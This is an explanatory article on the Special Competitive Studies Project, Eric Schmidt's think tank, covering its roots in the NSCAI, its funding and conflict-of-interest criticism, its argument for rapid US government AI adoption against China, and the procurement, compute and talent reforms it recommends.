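# The Special Competitive Studies Project's case for rapid AI adoption in the US government

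## What is the Special Competitive Studies Project, and where did its call for faster adoption come from?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that works on technology and national security. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it. SCSP argues that the US government must adopt artificial intelligence much faster in its armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian departments, or lose ground to China. Schmidt and much of SCSP's senior staff had made a version of this argument at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary government body that operated from 2018 to 2021.

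SCSP's argument is about "adoption," which here means putting AI into regular use in an organization's work. An agency that has only invented, bought or tested a system has not yet adopted it. "Diffusion" is the wider spread of a technology through a whole economy, a government or a group of countries. SCSP's discussions of obstacles to adoption also refer to "procurement," the rules and steps by which government buys goods and services, and "compute," the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI models.

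### The commission and its 2025 deadline

Congress created the NSCAI through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 and told it to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security and defense. Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners, according to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several other commissioners came from companies that sell computing services to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft.

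The NSCAI issued recommendations in batches timed to the budget calendar, whereas most commissions of this kind write one report and disband. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners explained that they were publishing just after the president's budget request, while Congress was drafting its spending and defense bills. They attached legislative language that a congressional aide could copy straight into a bill.

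The final report followed in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that despite some exciting experiments the government was "a long way from being 'AI-ready,'" and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to be ready by 2025. The main reason they gave for the urgency was China's aim of overtaking the United States in AI within a decade. They said the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated by the slow pace, because they had seen that large institutions could adopt AI. Schmidt and Work thought the worst shortage was of people with technical skills, ahead of money or equipment.

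NSCAI's *Chapter 3* defined an "AI-ready" Pentagon as a force whose members have basic digital literacy, along with the infrastructure and software needed for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations." A draft of the report, which Global Government Forum covered in *US defense must have foundations for AI integration by 2025* (2021), listed the foundations: a common digital infrastructure open to the Pentagon's own AI developers and key contractors, a technically literate workforce, and modern business practices that use AI. Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the commission also asked the Pentagon to raise its annual spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025.

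The target described foundations and habits of work without specifying how many systems should be in service or what share of staff should use them. The commission left it to the Pentagon to set its own performance goals for AI readiness by the end of 2021. Two people could therefore look at the same department in 2025 and reasonably disagree about whether it had met the deadline.

The commission's influence on legislation is easier to trace. In March 2020 it proposed that the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for getting AI into military use, report directly to the secretary of defense. By October, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) also accepted the deputy secretary, and Congress chose the deputy. Until then the head of the center had reported to the department's chief information officer, according to the *Summary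 of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) from HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research and policy.

The same act drew on two more of the commission's proposals from March 2020. The first was a steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology. Congress allowed but did not require the secretary of defense to create it, and set it to expire in October 2024. The second was a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of compute and data for researchers who could not afford their own. The commission had asked for a task force and a pilot program, and Congress ordered the task force. Stanford HAI also claims a leading role in shaping that provision.

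The NSCAI itself counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the act, according to Leishman (2021) in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. In the three cases above, Congress adopted a softer version of what the commission had recommended. That is still a strong record for an advisory body that had not yet published its final report.

### From public commission to private think tank

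The NSCAI closed on October 1, 2021, and Schmidt announced SCSP four days later. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the NSCAI's 756-page final report would continue its work, now funded by Schmidt himself.

SCSP and NSCAI share an unusual number of people. NSCAI's 2021 *Staff List* names five executive staff: Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, and the chief of staff, director of operations, general counsel and head of communications. All five went to SCSP and were still there in 2026. In August 2026, 12 of the 44 staff biographies on SCSP's *Who We Are* page mentioned earlier work for the commission. The page also listed five former commissioners among its many current and former expert advisers. Counting Schmidt and Work, nearly half of the original 15 commissioners have had a role at SCSP.

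The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had sued the NSCAI over transparency, called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. The phrase is hostile, but the change it describes is real. As a federal advisory committee, the NSCAI had duties to the public. By its own account, it streamed about 15 hours of public meetings, answered more than two dozen freedom-of-information requests and released over 2,500 pages of material. A private think tank has no such duties, but it also has no closing date and can choose its own subjects.

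SCSP used that freedom at once, setting out to cover technologies beyond AI and concerns beyond national security. It modeled itself on a Cold War effort, the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which ran from 1956 to 1961. Nelson Rockefeller conceived the project, and Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, directed it. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which ran the project, it brought together leaders from government, business and universities to identify the problems and opportunities the country would face over the next 10 to 15 years. They produced six specialized reports and a book for general readers that sold more than 400,000 copies. SCSP credits the project with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, and says it sees the same potential in itself. Kissinger endorsed SCSP in its *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies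 Project* (2021).

SCSP's design follows the Rockefeller project fairly closely. It has six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology platforms, and it focuses on the years to 2030. Bajraktari is its president and chief executive. He previously served under Work at the Pentagon and later worked in the White House as chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Yll Bajraktari*.

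Four people sit on the board of advisers under Schmidt. Michèle Flournoy and Work both served in the Obama administration, Flournoy as under secretary of defense for policy. Nadia Schadlow was a deputy national security adviser under Trump and, as Defense Daily noted, the principal author of the 2017 National Security Strategy. William "Mac" Thornberry, a Republican, chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and the 2021 defense act that carried many of the commission's proposals is named after him. The board is bipartisan, but its background is in defense, and none of the four made a career in civilian government, which SCSP's case also covers.

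### How SCSP tries to persuade

SCSP mainly produces long reports, as Rockefeller did, but it also has many other ways of reaching officials. It has written a series of memos addressed to the president, and it has a government affairs team of four, two of whom handled legislative affairs for the NSCAI. It holds "AI+" conferences, on AI combined with robotics, biotechnology or quantum science, and a large exhibition in Washington, the AI+ Expo. Serving officials attend its events. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, spoke at its first big summit in September 2022. In 2023 it ran wargames on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

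SCSP has recently returned to the commission format, convening a Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy and a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which published ten preliminary findings in October 2026. The robotics commission's name makes it easy to mistake for the same sort of body as the NSCAI, but the NSCAI was created by an act of Congress. Bajraktari and Martijn Rasser, an SCSP vice president, also host a live "President's Tech Brief" twice a week. When Fortune (2020) interviewed Rasser, he was at another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which was urging the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025.

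SCSP's emphasis has changed over these five years. Its first major report, "Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness," came out in September 2022 and broadly surveyed the contest with China across many technologies. Schmidt and Work presented it to reporters the day it was released, in a session recorded in George Washington University's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022). By 2025 SCSP's work had become more prescriptive. It wrote a transition roadmap for the incoming administration and pressed it to adopt a national robotics strategy. Waterman (2025) reports in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach* that SCSP called for a new Digital Command at the Pentagon that September. In 2026 its emphasis is on diffusion. That year's report, "The Open Frontier," is subtitled "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race," and SCSP's staff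 now includes an associate director for AI adoption. This is partly a return to an early theme of the NSCAI, which in 2019 listed adoption for defense and security as an "urgent national imperative" among its guiding principles. The scope has since grown from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to the whole economy and other countries.

### Schmidt's money and the conflict-of-interest criticism

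SCSP is a private foundation, the US tax category for charities funded mainly by one person, family or company. Its parent is another private foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which SCSP calls the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Eric Schmidt founded SCSP, chairs it and is the source of its money, and he also invests in AI companies.

Journalists had noticed the overlap while the NSCAI was still operating. In 2020 Fortune mentioned Schmidt's stakes in AI start-ups and his large holding in Alphabet, Google's parent, in an article on his warnings about China. Criticism sharpened in October 2022, when CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped to write AI laws without publicly disclosing investments in AI start-ups. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited that report in a letter to the secretary of defense that December. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2022), companies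 in which Schmidt had invested won Pentagon contracts worth millions of dollars while he chaired the NSCAI or the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology. Warren wrote that his investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" that such boards are a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering." A later press summary, PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, reports that Schmidt's venture funds, or funds in which he has a stake, had backed at least 57 AI companies.

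The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, has added two charges. In *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, it argued that Schmidt and people close to him played a major part in shaping the law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and that his investments stood to gain from it. The second charge, which Quartz reported from the group's research, is that in 2019, while Schmidt was chairing the NSCAI, his private foundation put $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio.

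At SCSP's launch, a year before the CNBC report, Schmidt said that federal research money had started his career and that his time on the Defense Innovation Board was a chance to "start giving back." The NSCAI stressed its openness and the consensus all 15 commissioners reached on the final report. Neither fully answers Warren's point, because open meetings do not show what a commissioner owns, and the consensus included executives whose companies could also expect to sell more if the government took the advice.

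An investor in AI companies gains when the government buys more AI, so Schmidt's investments are a reason to check SCSP's factual claims against sources he does not fund, but they are not evidence that the claims are false. The Hillhouse investment does well if Chinese AI companies do well, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Schmidt raises the alarm about China for profit. It is probably more accurate to say that he has money in so many parts of the industry that almost any advice he gives on AI will affect something he owns.

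## Why does SCSP say the United States must adopt AI quickly, and is it right?

Five claims recur in SCSP's texts, and its call for urgency depends on all of them, though SCSP has never set out its case as a numbered argument.

SCSP's argument starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, which changes every industry as electricity did, and that such technologies decide which countries are rich and powerful. SCSP makes this case most fully in a January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The memo places AGI in a line with the machine age, electrification and digitization, all of which SCSP credits the United States with leading. In the cover letter to SCSP's memos for the incoming Trump administration, *Seizing the Tech Future*, Bajraktari calls emerging technologies,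 chiefly AI, "a key determinant of national power."

SCSP then argues that the advantage goes to the country that uses AI widely, which may not be the one that invents it. In the AGI memo, SCSP said that the United States led "for now" in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, while China was better organized in ambition, adoption and infrastructure. SCSP calls the years to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future." Finally, it argues that without reform the US government will move too slowly and keep running small pilot programs while China pulls ahead.

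SCSP's argument for adopting AI quickly depends on both competition with China and a time limit. The competition distinguishes it from an ordinary case for modernizing government, but without the time limit it would only support adopting AI well, at whatever speed that takes.

### The comparison with China, then and now

The AGI memo reports that private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China, and that founders started 897 American AI companies that year. It also reports that China generated about twice as much electricity, which data centers consume in large amounts, with about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 compared with 4,439 in the United States. SCSP also cited an estimate that the Chinese government had pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least double what the US government had committed.

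The memo's chip figure, "at least double," was out of date when SCSP used it. It came from a 2020 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and Congress passed a large program of chip subsidies in 2022.

China has kept its lead in electricity generation. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper by Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Chinese output at about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than twice American output, and reports a further rise of about 250 terawatt-hours in 2024.

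Newer spending figures also show the United States ahead, but they cannot update the memo's ratio because they cover what big technology companies spend on their own data centers and equipment, whereas the memo counted private investment in AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years (Chan 2026). Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent.

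China has become less dependent on American chip suppliers, but it has not caught up. Chinese-made chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, Chan testified, whereas the American company Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more before 2023. But US-led export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, which struggle to produce leading-edge chips in volume.

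SCSP issued the memo's warning in January 2025, when the best Chinese models were closer to the best American ones than at any other point on SCSP's own chart. The chart, published later in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. This timing matters when judging the warning in 2026.

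### "The Open Frontier"

In October 2026 SCSP shifted its emphasis from building the best models to getting the world to use American ones. "The Open Frontier" is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to NewsUSA's *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, a sponsored article that summarizes it, SCSP's staff compare AI to telecommunications, where the United States led the world in wireless research but the Chinese company Huawei connected much of the globe because it competed better on cost, financing and speed of deployment. SCSP believes that China is repeating this strategy with capable, cheap, downloadable models and that developers are already moving toward them.

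SCSP values openness as a means to adoption, which it sees as the source of the advantage. The leading American laboratories mostly sell access through subscriptions and managed services, so SCSP wants the country to use more compute, capital and shared infrastructure to support a second group of companies that release open models. It also wants funding for tools that show whether a model works for a given purpose, and measurements of what each deployment costs, how long the work takes and what it achieves. On regulation, it would judge a model by its capabilities, uses and effects, and not only by whether its weights are public. In its January 2025 AGI memo, by contrast, SCSP discussed open models mainly as something a rival could turn into a weapon.

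Developers are indeed shifting toward Chinese models. Chan reports that these models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, concludes much as SCSP does that Washington is missing a race over diffusion and that African developers choose models on practical grounds such as price and access.

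The Huawei comparison is weaker. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the analogy already shapes American policy and questions whether policymakers are interpreting it correctly. Huawei sold expensive base stations and routers, which Chinese state credit helped customers buy, and countries that installed them cannot replace them cheaply. Developers can often swap one downloaded model for another far more easily. Habits, tools and derived models build up around a popular system, so there is some lock-in, but probably less than with telecom equipment.

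China may also restrict the release of its models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which basic models would stay free, frontier capabilities would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would remain inside China. If Beijing adopts this policy, the strongest Chinese models will no longer spread as SCSP fears.

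### Is China better at adopting AI?

Chan's testimony supports SCSP's case for adoption but contradicts its account of China's pursuit of AGI. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI in manufacturing, healthcare, science and government services, which is the purpose of their "AI Plus" initiative. SCSP's memo had cited two Beijing institutes as evidence of a national drive toward AGI. Those institutes could be pursuing AGI even if policymakers are not, but if Chan is right, a crash program to reach AGI first would be a response to something that is not Beijing's main goal. Schmidt has made a similar argument under his own name. According to CSIS, he and Selina Xu have argued that AGI distracts American technology companies while China pursues near-term applications.

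Focusing on adoption doesn't guarantee success at it, and the surveys that CSIS collects disagree about whether China or the United States is ahead. In July 2024, the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, though the Americans were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. In March 2025, McKinsey found nearly equal rates, 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America. Microsoft's figures from that November show the United States clearly ahead, with 26.3 percent of working-age people using AI compared with 15.4 percent in China, though China's larger population still gave it about 2.6 times as many users.

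China's lead is clearest in factories, where it had about 2.03 million robots at work in 2024, compared with about 394,000 in the United States. Not all of these robots use AI, but they give China more places to use it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other, because factories and robots that run the models also generate real-world data.

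The most useful evidence for SCSP's military argument comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and translated them with a model. They then read a large subset themselves, looking for work on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and consulted the original Chinese.

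The PLA wanted AI in every domain of warfare. It asked for software to help commanders make decisions, partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. It also asked for many ways to detect American ships and submarines. One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Most projects had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The PLA seemed to be looking for commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry.

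A request for a prototype, however, shows only that somebody in the PLA wanted one. Probasco and colleagues found no orders for major weapons systems and had no classified documents. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The documents are no longer online and the researchers withhold citations to them, so outsiders cannot easily check their readings. The study is good evidence that the PLA experiments widely and buys small things quickly. But the researchers did not build a matching sample of Pentagon requests, so it leaves open whether Chinese units use more AI than American ones. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers report that they have since found requests to deploy commercial language models, and deployment is a step closer to regular use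 than a prototype.

America does lead in models, the other half of SCSP's comparison, but the lead is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. All three compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough stand-in for comparing China with the United States. They also cover only released models, so they miss any that laboratories are holding back.

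Part of China's progress in catching up with American AI comes from copying American models. Anthropic, an American AI company, accuses four Chinese firms of using answers from at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own systems, a technique called distillation. SCSP treats this as a threat to the American lead but accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate copied capability from Chinese engineering. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress.

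A lead of three or four months helps SCSP's argument that use matters more than invention. If an agency takes six months to approve a new American model, it may lose the whole advantage, because a Chinese model of similar ability may be free to download before the agency's staff can use the American one.

But very little of this evidence concerns government offices, where SCSP most wants reform. Whether the US Treasury uses AI does not affect whether a start-up in Nairobi chooses Qwen or an American model. For the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the link to competition with China is direct, since they may have to face Chinese systems. For civilian departments, SCSP needs a different argument, either that government is a large enough customer to help American suppliers or that better public services are worth having anyway. The second is a good reason to adopt AI, but it is unrelated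 to competition with China.

### Is there a finish line in 2030?

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl criticizes the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race," but his objection also applies to SCSP. He denies that there is a single contest with a single winner. The United States and China compete over frontier models, over compute, over whose technologies and standards the world adopts, and over putting AI into machines such as robots and military platforms. A lead in one of these does not automatically carry over to the rest. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms lead in advanced AI services and Chinese firms lead in spreading cheaper technology and applying it to physical things.

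This weakens the claim about 2030 and the boldest version of the claim about national power, that one technology settles the whole balance. It does not weaken the claim that wide use matters, because two of Kahl's four contests are about use. SCSP could fairly reply that "The Open Frontier" already treats diffusion as a contest in its own right. But that reply is hard to reconcile with the AGI memo, in which SCSP promised that the right program could "secure dominance for the next century." Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* shows that the case for wide use doesn't depend on the promise of dominance, because it makes diffusion the key measure of success while describing a competition with several winners and no end.

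In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan share SCSP's view that AI is important. They call it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. If they are right, a decisive result by 2030 is unlikely, because ministries, armies and companies in both countries will still be learning to use the AI they already have. SCSP's own comparison with electrification supports this argument, since factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

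SCSP could make a good argument in reply: because organizations change slowly, those that start late will stay behind for a long time, so reform is urgent. But this argument only supports starting soon and continuing. It gives no reason to think the outcome will be settled by 2030. Kapoor and his colleagues also urge institutional reform, so they are closer to SCSP on the need to change government than their skepticism about speed suggests.

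The modest claim, that slow adoption is harmful, is therefore fairly well supported. The American lead in models is short, the PLA is trying out many uses, and an agency that could do its work better with AI forgoes some benefit each year it waits, whatever China does. A race could be won or lost by 2030 only if one side gained a lead before then that the other could not later reverse. So far, leads have shifted. On SCSP's own chart, the gap in models shrank by more than 20 points in 16 months and then tripled in the next ten. The NSCAI's 2025 deadline for military readiness has also passed, and the competition remains unsettled.

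The deadline could turn out to be real if AI took over so much of AI research that the leading country pulled away for good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that possibility seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But the contest would be among a few laboratories with enormous amounts of compute, and the speed at which most government departments adopt AI would hardly affect it. The best argument for a deadline is therefore about frontier research, while SCSP's best evidence for adoption describes a long competition, in which an agency usually has time to test a system before relying on it.

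## What does SCSP want the government to change, and how much of it has happened?

In 2025, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, about five times the 2023 total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Among the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were pilots or had not yet gone into service. That could mean that projects get stuck, as SCSP believes, or that many of them are new, which is closer to Brookings' interpretation. The inventories behind these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because agencies fill them in themselves, many entries have no identifier to follow from year to year, and the Pentagon does not have to report.

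SCSP made most of its recommendations in memos to the incoming Trump administration in early 2025. They concern procurement, compute, talent and government organization.

### Procurement

Suppose a benefits agency tries out a chatbot that answers the public's questions, and the trial succeeds in April 2026. The team needs money to run it permanently. Agencies start preparing their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so money requested that month would normally arrive in October 2027.

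The agency also needs a contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, suits products that stay the same for years, and its procedures can slow frequent changes. If the chatbot runs in a commercial cloud, the cloud service must pass FedRAMP, a government-wide security review that requires one large package of evidence at the start. The agency then checks the system itself and grants an "authorization to operate." When the supplier makes a major change, such as switching to a better model, the agency may have to check again. Even a survey asking the public whether the chatbot helped can take six to nine months to approve under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

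By October 2027 the model from the trial would be at least 18 months old, which is several times the length of the American lead over the best Chinese open models. The Technology Modernization Fund can pay for projects outside the budget cycle, and has funded more than 60 at 34 agencies. But applicants must write detailed plans covering several years, and the fund generally expects them to repay the money.

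The Pentagon has similar trouble, which Steckler (2026) examined through the case of autonomous drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, his study for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on interviews and his own service as an Army aviation officer. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget line of its own. Because its money came through the armed services, the services made the team use their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the drones.

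SCSP's main remedy would address that problem. *The Path to an Innovative and Lethal Military* (2025) proposes an innovation budget that starts at 1 percent of defense spending, roughly $8.5 billion a year at 2025 levels, and grows annually. The secretary of defense would spend it on AI, software and automation, and could start new projects at any time of year. For comparison, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025.

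Replicator is fairly good evidence for this idea, though money alone would not have made it succeed. Steckler points out that mass-producing drones would also require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. Congress would have to give up some control over what the Pentagon buys. Schmidt has an interest in the outcome, since his companies make interceptors, attack drones and small quadcopters.

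Mike Groen, a retired Marine general who once ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, puts less weight on money. He advises SCSP, but his September 2025 paper, *Reorienting Defense Technology Policy*, carries a notice that the views are his alone. Groen argues that the services already have access to the AI they need, but that nobody has ordered them to use it at scale or held them accountable for doing so. He wants the National Defense Strategy to set measures of progress and name the leaders responsible. He also wants frontline units to have the data and technical specifications to adapt equipment themselves, as Ukrainian units do.

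Groen objects to the Pentagon's decision to put its Chief Digital and AI Office under its research arm because he thinks this treats a mature technology as a research topic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes much the same criticism and adds that a shrinking Pentagon could end up with too few people to work as it used to and no AI tools to help it work differently.

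The technology is more mature for some tasks than for others. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. But the best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Groen's diagnosis fits headquarters software much better than it fits autonomous drones.

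The Pentagon has since changed its buying rules considerably. In November 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made "speed to capability" the guiding principle of acquisition, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The department has given single executives control over whole groups of related programs and abolished its slow formal process for deciding what the forces need. Steckler sees drawbacks to both changes, because the new offices must absorb work that several specialist teams used to do and companies may be less sure what to build. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, the Pentagon has removed barriers that it could remove without a change in law, but still lacks the policies, staff and infrastructure for broad use of AI.

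President Trump went further in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11. It gives defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to rework procurement so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. It does not create an innovation budget, and everything in it depends on funding from Congress.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos for civilian agencies in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. According to Brookings, OMB kept much of what the Biden administration had built, including chief AI officers, procurement reforms and inventories of AI uses. The government is also trying out a faster version of FedRAMP and negotiating some software prices for all agencies at once. These steps would help the chatbot through its contract and security review, but they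 don't shorten the budget cycle.

*Unleashing AI for National Prosperity*, SCSP's memo on AI governance, recommends that regulators copy the Food and Drug Administration's "predetermined change control plans," which let the maker of a medical device get approval in advance for a set of future updates. SCSP had fields like drug discovery and clean energy in mind, but an agency could use the same arrangement to let a supplier update a chatbot within agreed limits without a fresh security review each time.

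### Compute

SCSP worries about a shortage of compute for AGI and national security, where the government would need very large data centers, some of them suitable for classified work. It estimates in the governance memo that next-generation AI data centers need one to five gigawatts of power, as much as several power plants produce. Environmental reviews for the necessary grid upgrades can take more than three years. Brookings does not list a shortage of compute among the main obstacles in civilian agencies.

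In its January 2025 AGI memo, SCSP proposed building a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base in the Washington area. It expected the site to give agencies ready access to AGI applications, and expected rapid permitting and military engineers to make construction faster. A general would run the project under the president's AI czar, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

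SCSP also wants a national infrastructure bank that would offer low-interest loans, guarantee private loans and buy stakes in large AGI projects. When the government guarantees a loan, it promises to cover the lender's losses, so private lenders will finance projects they would otherwise think too risky. A limited amount of public money can therefore attract much more private money. The drawback is that taxpayers pay if demand for the data centers falls short.

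The governance memo also recommends faster permitting for transmission lines, nuclear plants, grid upgrades and chip factories. This may matter more than the choice of site, because a base provides land but the local grid may not have enough power for a cluster this large. SCSP calls its AGI programs affordable but doesn't give the cluster's size or price.

The government has come closest to SCSP's advice on permitting. One of the orders Trump signed with the July 2025 AI Action Plan aims to speed up permits for data centers. Another part of the plan, which Bajraktari describes in *Winning the AI Race*, would have the Department of Energy find federal sites for data centers and their power supply. The plan also calls for new exemptions from full environmental review. SCSP had asked for most of this, but so had many of the companies that build data centers.

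In Memorandum 11, the White House ordered a roadmap, due within 90 days, for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include secure AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI. These facilities could serve some of the same users as the cluster SCSP proposes, but the memorandum does not mention AGI, a military base near Washington or a general in charge. It also does not provide for an infrastructure bank.

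### Talent

Since 2016 the federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just under 3 percent of the listings mentioned AI. The share reached about 8 percent in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden. From the start of 2025 to Brookings's report in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists hired under Biden were probably still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration cut the workforce. Brookings could not tell how many had left. The Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, according to Steckler.

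SCSP wants the government to train more technology specialists and borrow others from companies. *Transform U.S. Education and Work Through Strategic Technology Integration* (2025) lists a skilled government technology workforce as one of its five objectives. SCSP's defense memo calls for a US Digital Service Academy, an idea from the NSCAI, to educate both military and civilian staff. Its governance memo proposes an exchange in which data experts from companies would work temporarily in agencies and federal experts would do the same in companies. Bajraktari made a related proposal in Defense One (2021), when he ran the NSCAI's staff. He wanted AI used in all major wargames and exercises so that troops could work with technologists and tell them what was wrong with the systems.

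SCSP's most original work on talent, *AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (2026), examines how AI could change Army officers' jobs. Researchers matched 131 of the Army's 177 officer specialties to civilian occupations in a Department of Labor database, which rates the importance and complexity of 41 work activities, such as "getting information," for each occupation. Infantry and artillery officers have no close civilian equivalent, so SCSP recruited people with that experience through LinkedIn and asked them to rate the same activities.

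SCSP then reviewed existing AI products and judged that AI could affect 23 of the 41 activities, up to a medium or high level of complexity. An activity did not count as affected if a specialty required more complexity than that. SCSP left out activities with an average importance below 2 and gave each of the rest a weight of 2 raised to the power of its average importance minus 2, so an activity rated 4 out of 5 counted four times as much as one rated 2. A specialty's "AI impact percentage" is the weight of its affected activities divided by the total weight. For example, if a specialty has activities with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and AI affects only the one with a weight of 2, the result is two-sevenths, or about 29 percent.

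The results ran from 25 percent for infantry officers in peacetime to 64.3 percent for family doctors, and about 80 percent of specialties scored 40 percent or more. AI seemed to matter more in war than in peace. In wartime, the infantry figure rose to 33.3 percent and the artillery figure rose from 33 to 39.7 percent. SCSP explains that gathering information and identifying objects become far more important in combat, while officers simplify some tasks to carry them out under stress.

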